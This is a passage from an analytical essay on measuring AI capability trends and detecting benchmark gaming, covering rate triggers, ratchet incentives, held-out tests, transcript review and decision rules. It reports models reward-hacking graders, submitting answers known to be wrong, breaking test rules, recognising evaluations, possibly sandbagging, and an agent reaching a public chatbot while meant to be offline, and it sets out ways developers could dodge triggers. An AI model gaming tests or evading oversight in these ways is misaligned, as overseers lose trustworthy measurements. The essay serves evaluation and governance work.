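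Delaying one launch shortens the time before the next, so the next model's rate comes out slightly higher. To keep its measured rate low, the company would have to keep delaying launches or slow its research. Slowing its research to stay below the trigger would not be gaming, because the underlying pace would have changed too.

The early version works because the February model is just old enough on 1 May to replace the January model in the comparison. An evaluator who compared the new model with every earlier one at least three months older would still find the ratio of 2.2. Anterola and colleagues' formula for their five-times proposal allows for such comparisons. They say that checking only the nearest eligible model is enough as long as the rate of improvement isn't falling. In the example, the rate falls from 5 points in January to 2 points a month afterwards.

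The company would have to plan ahead to raise the baseline. If the baseline period lasts a year, the company could retest the last model in that period with a higher effort setting. An extra 2 points would raise the baseline from 15 to 17 points a year. A moving baseline rises even if nobody changes a score. Fixing the period in advance keeps the baseline from rising, provided that nobody can later revise the scores in it.

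Revising the index is the hardest method for outsiders to judge. Developers have to replace benchmarks that have become too easy and fix errors in their software, and any of these changes can alter the slope. In the example, removing one benchmark on which the new model did unusually well could lower the gain from 11 points to 9.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer using any of these methods to avoid a rate trigger. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of its trend, but that isn't an example, because the omission made progress look faster. Evidence of manipulated timing would be hard to find, because companies delay launches for many reasons and rarely publish all of those reasons.

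Commercial incentives usually push scores up rather than down, because a company that wants customers will choose the settings and model versions that score highest. If it has always done this to the same extent, the inflation has little effect on the slope. If it has only just started, the slope rises and the trigger may fire, raising a false alarm about safety.

### The ratchet effect

Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for what happens when planners set targets from past performance. Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after a good year. A manager who exceeded the plan earned a bonus once but faced a higher target afterwards, so managers had a reason to hold back output.

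The economist Martin Weitzman published a model of this in 1980. In a simple version, the manager earns a fixed bonus for each unit above the target, and the planner updates the target each year:

new target = old target + λ × (output − old target)

This is the formula for exponential smoothing, with λ as the weight. An extra unit of output this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. These increases add up to one unit. If the manager cares about future bonuses as much as present ones, the extra unit earns him nothing overall. Choosing a smaller λ only spreads the loss over more years.

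A safety rule could create the same incentive. Suppose a regulator requires an agent's rate of unauthorised actions to fall each year by 20% of the previous year's rate. The current rate is 10 per 1,000 runs, and the developer has found a fix that would lower it to 5. If the developer releases the whole fix now, it must reach 4 next year, which requires a new discovery. If it releases the fix in stages, it can report 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and comply for three years without another discovery. At a million runs a year, holding back the fix would cause about 4,500 extra unauthorised actions over those three years.

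This isn't gaming by the definition used so far, because the metric matches the agent's true rate throughout. The damage is arguably worse, since the rule gives the developer a reason to keep its agent less safe than it could be. The same incentive can arise without a regulator if a company bases its teams' targets on last year's results.

If a capability trigger uses a moving baseline, a company has a reason to show fast progress early so that it can progress faster later without setting off the trigger. With a fixed baseline, a company that has made a sudden large gain has a reason to release part of it now and the rest later. No one has shown that AI developers do either, but the economics suggests that they would be tempted to if crossing the threshold were expensive enough.

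## Telling gaming from noise, and detecting it

A real change, noise, a systematic shift and gaming can all move a score in the same way, but they should produce different results when the evaluator tests again.

### What each explanation predicts

Noise doesn't consistently raise or lower scores, and it shrinks when the evaluator repeats the test independently. Repeating the test doesn't remove gaming, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them again. Gaming also shifts scores towards the rewarded result, which is usually a higher score but can be a lower one on tests of dangerous capabilities. It has less effect on a test that the developer and the model couldn't anticipate.

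| Explanation for a gain | Same test, run again | Direction | New test that nobody could prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Gain remains | Up | Gain remains |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Gain shrinks | None | Gain shrinks |
| Luck in the choice of test items | Gain remains | None | Gain shrinks |
| A more lenient grader | Gain remains | Up | Gain remains if the same grader marks it |
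| Test items in the training data by accident | Gain remains | Up | Gain shrinks |
| Gaming | Gain remains | Towards the rewarded result | Gain shrinks |

Luck in the choice of items is easy to mistake for gaming, because its effect also persists across reruns and disappears on new tasks. Only the direction of the score gap across many models separates the two, since luck should lower public scores about as often as it raises them. Suppose a developer's public scores exceed its scores on new tests for 10 of its 12 models. If luck alone decided each case, the public score would be higher for 10 or more models only about 2% of the time. The comparison must include every model, because models picked for their high public scores would show the same pattern without gaming, through the winner's curse.

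Systematic shifts look even more like gaming. A lenient grader raises every score, and leaked test items raise scores only on the test that leaked. Rerunning older models reveals a change of grader or harness but not a leak. Training on test items can produce the same scores whether it was accidental or deliberate, so telling the two apart requires examining how the developer collected and filtered its training data.

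### Updating the odds

The evaluator can combine these clues using Bayes' rule. The evaluator starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies each one by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

In a hypothetical example, a new model scores 8 points above the trend's prediction. Before seeing the score, the evaluator gave a 70% chance that any deviation from the trend would be only noise, 20% that capability had really jumped, and 10% that the developer had gamed the test. Noise produces a deviation this large 6% of the time. A real jump or gaming does so 40% of the time, because many jumps and gaming attempts have smaller effects. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 4.2 for noise (70 × 0.06), 8 for a real jump and 4 for gaming, which rescale to 26%, 49% and 25%.

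She then reruns both models, and the gain is still there. The chance of that is again 6% if the jump was noise, but 80% if it was real or if the developer gamed the test. Last, she uses a held-out test with similar tasks. The chance that most of the gain disappears there is 90% if the jump was noise, 15% if it was real and 80% if the developer gamed the first test.

| Evidence so far | Noise | Real jump | Gaming |
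|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| A surprising gain | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| The gain survives a repeat run | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| Most of the gain disappears on the held-out test | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Or the gain also appears on the held-out test | Under 1% | 89% | 10% |

The repeat run almost rules out noise as an explanation, but a real jump is still twice as likely as gaming, as it was at the start. Even a hundred reruns wouldn't change that ratio, because the gain would last under either explanation. The held-out test helps distinguish them but isn't conclusive, since a real gain can be too narrow to appear on other tasks.

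The starting probabilities matter too. An evaluator who began with 2% for gaming and 28% for a real jump would end at about 25% for gaming after the same three results. She and her colleague could therefore disagree about whether the developer was gaming even if they agreed on all the evidence.

The example leaves out systematic shifts. If a lenient new grader had marked both tests, the gain would have appeared on both, and the evaluator would have mistaken it for a real jump. She should therefore rerun the older model with the new grader before starting this calculation.

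### The biology trials

Anthropic's biology trials show how much harder this is with real data. In each trial, experts with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, some with help from a Claude model and others with only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The table combines results that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview.

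| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period allowed | 2 days | 4 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| People helped by the model | Not stated | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.668, later given as 0.61 | 0.52 | Not stated |
| Average critical failures | 8.4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Score relative to the control group | 1.82 times | 1.97 times | Not stated | Not stated |

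The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is small compared with the likely error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, then with 10 people in the Opus 4.5 group and 11 in its control group, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. That range includes Opus 4's result and extends well beyond the twofold warning signal.

Differences between the trials also affect the ratio. The average score rose by 34% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the second control group also did better, perhaps because it had twice as many days, so the ratio rose by only 8%. The later figure for Opus 4.5's score is 0.61 rather than 0.668. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below Opus 4's.

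Noise could easily explain why people then did worse with Opus 4.6. If the number of critical failures varies between people with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two groups of 10 has a standard error of 0.9, close to the observed difference of 1.0. A trial of this size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a real difference of one failure, and raising that chance to 80% would require about 63 people in each group.

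Evaluation awareness is another possible explanation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it didn't mention this. He agrees with Anthropic that the effect on its evaluations has been small so far. Anthropic's finding doesn't show that the model recognised the biology trial or held anything back in it. Ordinary refusals are unlikely to explain the result because Anthropic used a version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards, but deliberate underperformance would show up only as worse protocols.

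A real decline is also plausible, because the model's other biology results were mixed. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on two automated virology tasks (0.79 vs. 0.845 and 0.90 vs. 0.912). It scored higher on questions about creative biology (0.603 vs. 0.524) and passed all six thresholds on a set of computational tasks, where Opus 4.5 had passed three. A narrow loss of virology skill, underperformance on the most sensitive tests, or noise in the two virology scores would each fit this pattern. The trial also used an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6, which may have been weaker at this task than the released model.

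The Opus 4.6 group also had one day less than the Opus 4.5 group, which could be a fourth explanation. The better result for Mythos Preview doesn't help to choose between the explanations, since we would expect a recovery under any of them.

Anthropic could narrow the possible explanations by randomly assigning people to the old or new model within one trial, with the same deadline and graders, and publishing every individual result. This would remove the deadline as an explanation, along with most of the noise. To look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), it could add a harmless protocol of similar difficulty. If the new model matched the old one there and fell behind only on the dangerous protocol, sandbagging would become more likely, although a gap in the model's knowledge of viruses would produce the same result.

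### Held-out and rewritten tests

The most direct way to detect gaming is to write new test items that match the old ones and compare scores on the two sets. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school maths problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark, and checked that people found the two sets similarly hard. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the original problems, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

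A gap can arise without gaming if the new items are harder. The remedy is to subtract the gap for reference models that could not have trained on the public items:

inflation = (public score − new score) for the model − (public score − new score) for the reference models

If a model drops by 8 points and the reference models drop by 5, only 3 points need explaining. But each of the four scores adds noise. Even without reference models, comparing two sets of 100 questions at a pass rate of about 80% has only a 14% chance of detecting a 5-point inflation. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 1,000 questions per set.

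Writing thousands of good problems is expensive, so evaluators often change the names, numbers or wording of old ones, which makes a memorised answer wrong. This saves less than it seems to, because variants of one problem add much less information than separate problems, as Qiu found with maths templates. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes or make a problem harder, and a model that works out its answers but often makes errors when the wording is unfamiliar will lose points too.

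*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent safety benchmarks, included held-out tests of whether the benchmarks measure what they should. It ranks the results of these tests as its weakest evidence because the tests had too little statistical power.

Both methods detect only advantages that are specific to the old items. If a developer has trained a model intensively on a test's format, its scores on new items in the same format will be just as inflated. A model that deliberately underperforms on every dangerous question will also do equally badly on old and new ones, so there will be no gap to detect.

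A held-out test also loses its value with use. A developer that sees its score after every training run can keep whichever changes raise it, and after enough runs the model will fit the held-out test too. Limiting how often developers receive scores and replacing some of the items each year both slow this down.

### Scores bunched near a threshold

If people adjust scores to land on the right side of a threshold, there will be too many scores just on that side and too few on the other. Economists test for this by sorting scores into narrow bins, fitting a smooth curve on each side of the threshold, and comparing the heights of the two curves at the threshold. Justin McCrary published the standard version of this density test in 2008.

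In New York, for example, teachers graded their own schools' high-school exit exams, and many scores fell exactly on the pass mark or just above it. Thomas Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs. The bunching largely disappeared after the authorities stopped schools from regrading papers near the pass mark and moved grading away from the students' own schools. This drop after the grading changed is stronger evidence of gaming than the bunching alone.

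This method is borrowed from other fields and seems to have no published application to AI evaluations. With capability triggers, scores just below the threshold would be suspicious. With rate triggers, an analyst could look for an excess of ratios just under two, or of launches just after a trigger would have stopped firing.

The main obstacle is the small number of scores. If the true distribution is smooth, a score close to the threshold is about equally likely to be on either side. With 20 scores near the threshold, 15 or more would fall below it by chance only 2% of the time. With four, all would fall below it 6% of the time, so even the most extreme result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A regulator would have to pool results from many companies and thresholds.

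A reader could easily see a pattern in a few of Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5. The biology ratio was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2, and the model solved 21 of 45 difficult programming problems, where the threshold was more than half. But it scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks, just over the threshold of 0.6. Two of these three scores fell on the convenient side, below the threshold. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, at least two of the three would fall below half the time.

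Bunching can also occur without gaming. A developer that must reduce an agent's unauthorised actions to 5 per 1,000 runs may work on the problem until the rate reaches 4.9 and then turn to something else. Its scores will bunch on the passing side, even though every score is accurate.

The test uses only scores near the current threshold, so it cannot detect changes to the threshold itself. For Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's warning signals in the biology trial was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered this to fewer than 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. Two months later, the people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old signal but was far from the new one. The change isn't evidence of gaming. Anthropic had already called the old threshold highly conservative and warned that it might change, and it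 made the change after consulting experts and before publishing the Mythos Preview result.

### Benchmarks that disagree with a model's profile

From its estimates of capability and difficulty, an index such as the ECI can also predict how well a model should do on each benchmark. A score far above or below its prediction deserves a closer look:

surprise = (actual score − predicted score) / standard error of the difference

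The prediction should come from the other benchmarks only. Otherwise an inflated score raises the model's estimated capability and partly hides itself.

Psychologists use similar "person-fit" statistics to find exam candidates who fail easy questions but solve hard ones, which can be a sign of copied answers. In AI evaluation, people have mostly made the comparison informally. METR, for example, used other benchmarks to judge GPT-5.6 Sol after cheating made the model's time horizon unusable.

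A formal check would raise some false alarms by chance. For 20 models on 40 benchmarks there are 800 comparisons, and about two of them should be more than three standard errors from the prediction even if nothing is wrong. Real specialisation would raise many more false alarms. A company that sells programming tools will build models that are unusually good at programming, so their programming scores will stand out without any gaming. The check would also miss a developer that inflates every benchmark by a similar amount, because the model's relative scores would stay about the same. It works best for choosing which scores to examine with a held-out test.

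Sometimes two ways of scoring the same answers disagree, which can reveal a problem without any other benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* demonstrated this with R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The usual metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

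F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

which here is 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent and the program can't.

OpenAI's o3-mini was the best model at recognising safe records, labelling 97% of them correctly, but its F1 was only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, does much better at separating o3-mini from a model that gives every record the same label. Such a model scores 0.5, while o3-mini's published figures imply a score of about 0.76.

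A developer could therefore produce a rising trend in F1 by making its model give warnings more readily on all inputs. The audit shows that this is possible but doesn't show that anyone has done it. If F1 rises between two models and balanced accuracy doesn't, an evaluator should check whether the newer model just gives more warnings. Running a constant answer through the scoring rule takes almost no effort, and benchmark designers could do it before publishing a test.

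### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records what a model did during a test, including the pages it opened and the commands it ran. Reviewers can search transcripts for solutions that the test's designers did not intend. Transcript review is the only method here that examines how a model got its score, and AI developers already use it routinely.

In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, the web-search test. In March, it checked them again with an improved pipeline for detecting cheating. The new pipeline found nine unintended solutions that the original had missed in the model's best single-agent run. Anthropic marked all nine as wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, a drop that matches nine of the test's 1,266 questions.

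For the version in which several agents work together, the improved pipeline flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran those questions again, and the agents still solved five of them. This score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. (The difference is equal to seven questions, one more than these counts imply.)

Marking a flagged answer as wrong, unlike rerunning the question, assumes that the model couldn't have found the answer honestly. But the agents found the answer honestly for 5 of the 11 questions that were rerun. If the same share applied to the single-agent run, it would have answered about four of its nine flagged questions correctly on a rerun, and its score should have fallen by about 0.4 points instead of 0.7.

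Both corrections are smaller than the sampling error of about 1.2 points in the single-agent score, so they hardly change the estimate of the model's ability. They matter more in comparisons between scores. Anthropic also reported the single-agent score with smaller limits on the text the model could generate, including 69.67% at 3 million tokens. Raising the limit from 3 million to 10 million tokens originally added 5.1 points. After the correction it added 4.3, but Anthropic rechecked only the best run. Some of the score at 3 million tokens may also come from unintended solutions, which would make the corrected gain too small. An analyst who corrects only the newest score in a series will introduce the same kind of error into the trend.

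For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, an older Claude model reviewed all the transcripts from the version with web access. People then checked every transcript it had flagged, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. The human check removes false positives but doesn't cover the transcripts that the model didn't flag. The BrowseComp update shows that this kind of review does miss cases.

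A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations can also estimate how many cases reviewers have missed. Suppose two reviewers work independently. The first flags 20 real cases, the second flags 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 cases, or 60%, so her 15 cases are probably about 60% of the total. That gives an estimated total of 25, and since the two reviewers found 23 cases between them, about two are missing. If both reviewers are models from the same family, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low.

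Transcripts can also show when the evaluator's set-up causes the problem. Two versions of Anthropic's code speed-up test forbade certain methods, but the test software kept prompting the model to look for further improvements. Anthropic found that this often led recent models to break the rules in ways its grader didn't reject. The scores then reflected both skill and willingness to break the rules, so Anthropic dropped the two versions.

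Reviewers can look for gaming in training as well as in tests. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and had Opus 4.7 summarise them and look for worrying behaviour. In about one training episode in 1,000, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would please a grader, even where that differed from what the task was meant to achieve. In some cases it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

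Anthropic describes this as an increase over earlier models, but it is comparing against anecdotal findings, so there is no earlier rate from which to calculate a trend. The increase may also be partly due to the model writing down more of its real reasoning, which would make it mention graders more often even if it thought about them no more than before. Cases in which the model's written reasoning misrepresented what it went on to do fell by more than half from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The method's most serious weakness is that reviewers can't see a motive that a model never writes down.

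### Comparing tests with real use

If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, the difference can reveal gaming that no test would show on its own. Car regulators make the same comparison when they measure emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. With AI models, the comparison is difficult because users ask for different things than evaluators do. For example, an agent may break rules more often in tests because the tests contain more situations that encourage it.

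Developers therefore also check how realistic their tests are. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic took transcripts of 89 real internal programming sessions and of three kinds of test, and at the end of each transcript asked the model how likely the session was to be an artificial test. It then measured how well the model's answers separated each kind of test from the real sessions.

The model easily recognised tests in which another AI simulated the user and the tool results. Anthropic calls this concerning because it works much harder than most evaluators to make such tests realistic. The model had more trouble recognising tests that continued real sessions on an isolated computer, which may be partly because only a few turns at the end were artificial. With only 89 real sessions, the share that the model mistook for tests could be off by up to 10 percentage points either way.

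The question measures whether the model can tell a test from real work when asked, not whether it thinks about the difference unprompted. The answer is also relative, so a model could rate a test as less realistic than real work and still find it plausible. The check relies on the model's own report, and Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious model could easily sandbag it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern. In its results, which Anthropic published, Opus 4.8 could reliably tell the institute's evaluations from real use when asked. It could also tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.3% of runs on one evaluation, up from 21.7% for Opus 4.7, but in only 1.2% of runs on another, down from 3.4%.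 A model can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often, so a fall in such remarks isn't good evidence that tests have become more convincing.

To test whether Opus 4.8 behaves differently when it recognises a test, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal patterns that represent awareness of being tested. Its behaviour changed only modestly. This is better evidence than the model's own report because the experiment intervenes on the suspected cause. But the result depends on having found the right patterns, and a modest average change could hide a large change in a few important situations. Anthropic considers the model's awareness of tests and its reasoning about graders to be trends worth watching.

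Deliberate underperformance is still harder to detect. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators published a controlled exercise in which one team trained five models, some of them to underperform on purpose, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Additional training on the test task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so using it for detection would produce false positives.

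### When finding nothing means little

A test's power is the chance that it will detect gaming if gaming occurred. If the power is low, a clean result is likely whether or not there was any gaming, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer gamed a benchmark, and uses a test that wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time.

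| Power of the test | Chance of gaming after a clean result | Chance of gaming after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

If a test has 20% power, a clean result lowers the chance of gaming only from 30% to 27%, while a positive result would more than double it from 30%. An evaluator can therefore have good reason to investigate a positive result from a weak test, even though a clean result would offer little reassurance.

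Detecting rare behaviour requires large samples. If a model speculates about its grader in 0.1% of episodes, a reviewer who reads 500 transcripts has only a 39% chance of seeing an example. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 continued an attempt to undermine safety research in 1% of runs and Opus 4.7 in none, and described the increase as probably within noise. That is fair, but the same noise means the result can't rule out that Opus 4.8 is worse.

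*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem for tests of harmful behaviour. It compares the sizes of eight widely used sets of tests with a theoretical boundary, and finds them adequate on one side of it and far short on the other. The calculation uses only each set's size and assumed rates of harm, so it doesn't rank the tests by quality.

A large test also can't detect a problem it doesn't measure, as two of the eight sets illustrate. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that measure whether a model refuses too often, so a perfect result on them doesn't show whether the model helps with harmful requests. The version of SafetyBench in the comparison has 2,100 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but its designers had removed items with highly sensitive keywords, so it can't show how a model handles those items.

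Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent tests each have 50% power and all come back clean, the chance of gaming in the example falls from 30% to about 6%. But a model that consistently underperforms, and never writes down why, could pass a held-out test, a rewritten test and a transcript review. Three clean results are barely stronger evidence against that kind of gaming than one.

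## When acting on a trend is justified

Even after repeat runs, held-out tests and transcript reviews, an evaluator can usually say only how likely it is that a change is real. Whether that probability is high enough to act on depends on the drawbacks of the response and how much harm it would prevent.

### Weighing false alarms against missed changes

A developer can make two mistakes. It can respond when nothing has changed, at a cost of F, or fail to respond to a real change, at a cost of M. If the chance of a real change is p, the expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Responding is cheaper when

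p > F / (F + M)

The hypothetical company from earlier has scores that normally rise by 16.36 points a year. Based on its newest model's score, the pace appears to have at least doubled over 134 days. With an error of 4.4 points per score, a measured increase this large would occur 50% of the time if the pace had doubled and 17% of the time if it hadn't. An evaluator who gave a doubling a 10% chance before seeing the score should now give it 25%.

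The next table applies the rule to two responses, with invented costs in millions of dollars. M is the harm prevented minus the cost of the response, because the developer pays for the response even when the change is real.

| Response | F | Harm prevented if the change is real | M | Respond if p is above | Respond at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more weeks of testing | 1 | 21 | 20 | 5% | Yes |
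| Halting training for three months | 300 | 500 | 200 | 60% | No |

When each score has an error of 4.4 points, an apparent doubling justifies the testing but not the halt. If the error were 2.2 points, an apparent doubling would raise the chance of a real doubling to 65%, which is enough to justify both.

The rule's weak point is the estimate of harm. If halting would prevent $5 billion of harm instead of $500 million, the required probability falls from 60% to 6%. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to halt because they estimate the harm differently.

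The decision also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company in the table would bear only half of the $500 million in harm and ignored the rest. Halting would then cost it $300 million to avoid a loss of $250 million, so it would not halt even if it were certain that the pace had doubled. A regulator who counted all the harm would require a halt once the probability of a doubling reached 60%.

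The burden of acting also differs between companies. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), the policy director of METR, writes that a start-up with 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. He also discusses developers who believe that halting would prevent little harm because rivals already have equally dangerous models. The original proposal for if-then commitments allowed such a developer to continue if it notified the authorities, called for state intervention and told the public how high it thought the risk was.

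### Deming's funnel

Responding to every fluctuation can waste money and make results worse. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a target on a table. The marbles scatter around the target even if nobody moves the funnel. They scatter more widely if someone tries to correct each error in full, for example by moving the funnel 3 cm to the left of its current position when a marble lands 3 cm too far right.

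That correction cancels an error that wasn't going to happen again, so it adds a new one:

next distance from target = new random error − last random error

The two errors are independent and each has variance σ², so the variance of the landing point is 2σ², twice what it would be with a fixed funnel. Correcting only a share g of each error gives a variance of 2σ² / (2 − g). Small corrections add little scatter but are slow to remove a real shift, such as one caused by a knock to the table.

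| Share of each error corrected | Variance if nothing has changed | Part of a real shift left after three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00σ² | 100% |
| One fifth | 1.11σ² | 51% |
| Half | 1.33σ² | 13% |
| All | 2.00σ² | None |

Deming's demonstration assumes a stable process, which is best left uncorrected. If the underlying quantity drifts at random, the best share of each observed deviation to correct is the Kalman filter's weight, K. In the earlier example, where real variation was small compared with measurement noise, K was 0.27.

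A developer could repeat the experiment with an agent's permissions. Suppose the developer wants to hold unauthorised actions at 5 per 1,000 runs, because stricter permissions would make the agent less useful. If it tightens or loosens the permissions every month to cancel the last deviation from 5, the standard deviation of the count rises from 2.2 to about 3.2.

Developers probably find it easier to add a restriction than to remove one. If the true monthly rate stays at 5 and a developer adds a restriction whenever the count reaches 8, it will add about three in two years even though the agent hasn't changed. Each restriction makes the agent a little less useful, and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake, because the next count will usually be lower.

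### Corrections that arrive late

Detection delay is only part of the time between a change and its correction. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

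For trends, the delays last months. In the earlier safety example, the three-month average prompted action in month 10. If a stricter permission system takes three months to build, it will be ready in month 13. By then the developer may have replaced the agent that caused the problem, and the new system would then restrict a successor that doesn't need it.

Late corrections can also overshoot. Suppose the rate of unauthorised actions jumps to 4 above its target, with no noise. Every month the developer starts a correction equal to the current error, and each correction takes two months to work. The rate stays 4 above target for two months, reaches the target in the third, falls 4 below it for two months, and returns to the target. This cycle repeats indefinitely because the developer keeps correcting errors that earlier corrections will already remove. The developer could avoid this by accounting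 for corrections that haven't taken effect yet, or by correcting only a quarter of the error each month. The smaller corrections bring the rate back smoothly, but after four months nearly a third of the original jump remains.

### Remedies and what they cost

A developer that plans several increasingly disruptive responses, and sets a required probability for each, can do something useful at a probability of 25% without halting its work. The danger is that it stops at the least disruptive step and treats more testing as a sufficient response to any signal. A deadline for deciding on the next step would help prevent this.

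The developer can also require confirmation before it escalates. Suppose the extra tests give a positive result 80% of the time if the pace has doubled and 10% of the time if it hasn't. A negative result lowers the chance of a real doubling from 25% to 7%, while a positive one raises it to 73%, above the 60% needed for a halt. In the table's units, the expected cost of halting only after a positive result is $32.5 million, compared with $50 million for never halting and $225 million for halting at once. But confirmation takes time, and its advantage over never halting disappears if the delay adds more than about $88 million of harm when a needed halt comes late. The tests must also be independent of the original signal, so rerunning the same benchmarks isn't enough.

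Using separate thresholds for starting and ending a measure prevents frequent switching. Suppose a developer restricts its agent when the monthly count, taken from tests without the restriction, is 8 or more, and lifts the restriction when the count is lower. If the true rate stays at 8, the developer will switch about six times a year. Lifting the restriction only when the count is 4 or below reduces this to about twice a year, but keeps the restriction in place longer than necessary. Once the true rate has fallen to 5, lifting the restriction takes 2.3 months on average instead of 1.2.

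Stating the condition for ending a restriction also makes it easier to judge a decision to relax it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted teams, then put models with comparable capabilities on general sale two weeks later. Better safeguards or commercial pressure could explain this. If OpenAI had published what would have to change before a general release, outsiders could check whether the release met that condition.

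Combining a rate trigger with a level trigger focuses attention on fast progress near a dangerous level. One way is to start work on safeguards when

(dangerous score − current score) / pace < time needed to build the safeguards

If preparations take nine months, the developer should start them when the score is about 11 points below the dangerous level at a pace of 15 points a year, or 22.5 points below it at double that pace. An error in the measured pace changes the starting date, but doesn't by itself trigger a response while the score is far below the dangerous level. But using this formula requires specifying a dangerous score, and nobody can name one for automated AI research.

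A developer that fixes the method in advance, including the benchmarks, baseline and list of eligible models, can't choose a convenient version after seeing the result. But a fixed method becomes outdated. Gasser and colleagues point to a solution from medicine, where US guidance on AI-enabled devices provides for a Predetermined Change Control Plan that sets out which changes a manufacturer may make later and how it will validate them. Gasser and colleagues also propose sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Several models should have scores on both the old and new benchmarks, or each expiry will break the trend.

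Independent measurement removes some of the incentive to produce a convenient answer. Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives, since a single evaluator may come to depend on the company it assesses. This takes money and time, and the evaluators need access to models before release. Publishing results isn't a substitute for independent measurement. Painter worries that companies will release detailed evaluations that no outside expert examines, and that readers will mistake an exploratory test for proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

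### Publishing the rule and withholding the questions

If a company publishes its exact rule, outsiders can check whether it followed the rule and whether it later changed the baseline. But anyone who knows the rule can also work out how to avoid triggering it, for example by delaying a launch for two weeks. Keeping the rule secret from the public doesn't solve this, because the company that wrote it still knows it. A regulator could keep a rule secret from companies, but companies then couldn't prepare for it or challenge its use.

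Keeping the test questions secret eases the conflict. A regulator can publish the formula, the baseline, the dates that count and the required response, while an independent body withholds the questions. The developer then knows which skills the test covers but can't train on the answers. Exam boards do much the same when they publish a syllabus and a marking scheme. The independent body could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand and release the questions when it retires them. Outsiders could then check the test and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the questions.

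Withheld questions become less secret over time, because a developer that runs the test on its own servers can record them. Replacing them all for every model prevents leaks but gives up paired comparisons, which roughly halved the number of questions needed in the earlier example. A mixture of old and new questions is a reasonable compromise. Withholding questions doesn't stop anyone from choosing convenient release dates or baselines, so the published part of the rule has to address those.

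### The argument against rate triggers

The case against making companies act on a rate of change has three premises:

1. A company releases too few comparable models for anyone to measure a change in its pace both quickly and accurately.
2. Even an accurate measurement doesn't reveal the cause, and the right response depends on the cause.
3. A company can keep its measured pace below the trigger by adjusting its release dates, benchmarks or baseline.

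Model releases provide few data points, but responses that take little effort don't need accurate measurements. A 25% chance was enough to justify more testing. Developers can also collect other data more often. As tests of ability become harder to build, Painter suggests basing commitments on how much people use AI in research, or on incident reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes data on AI use in research. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

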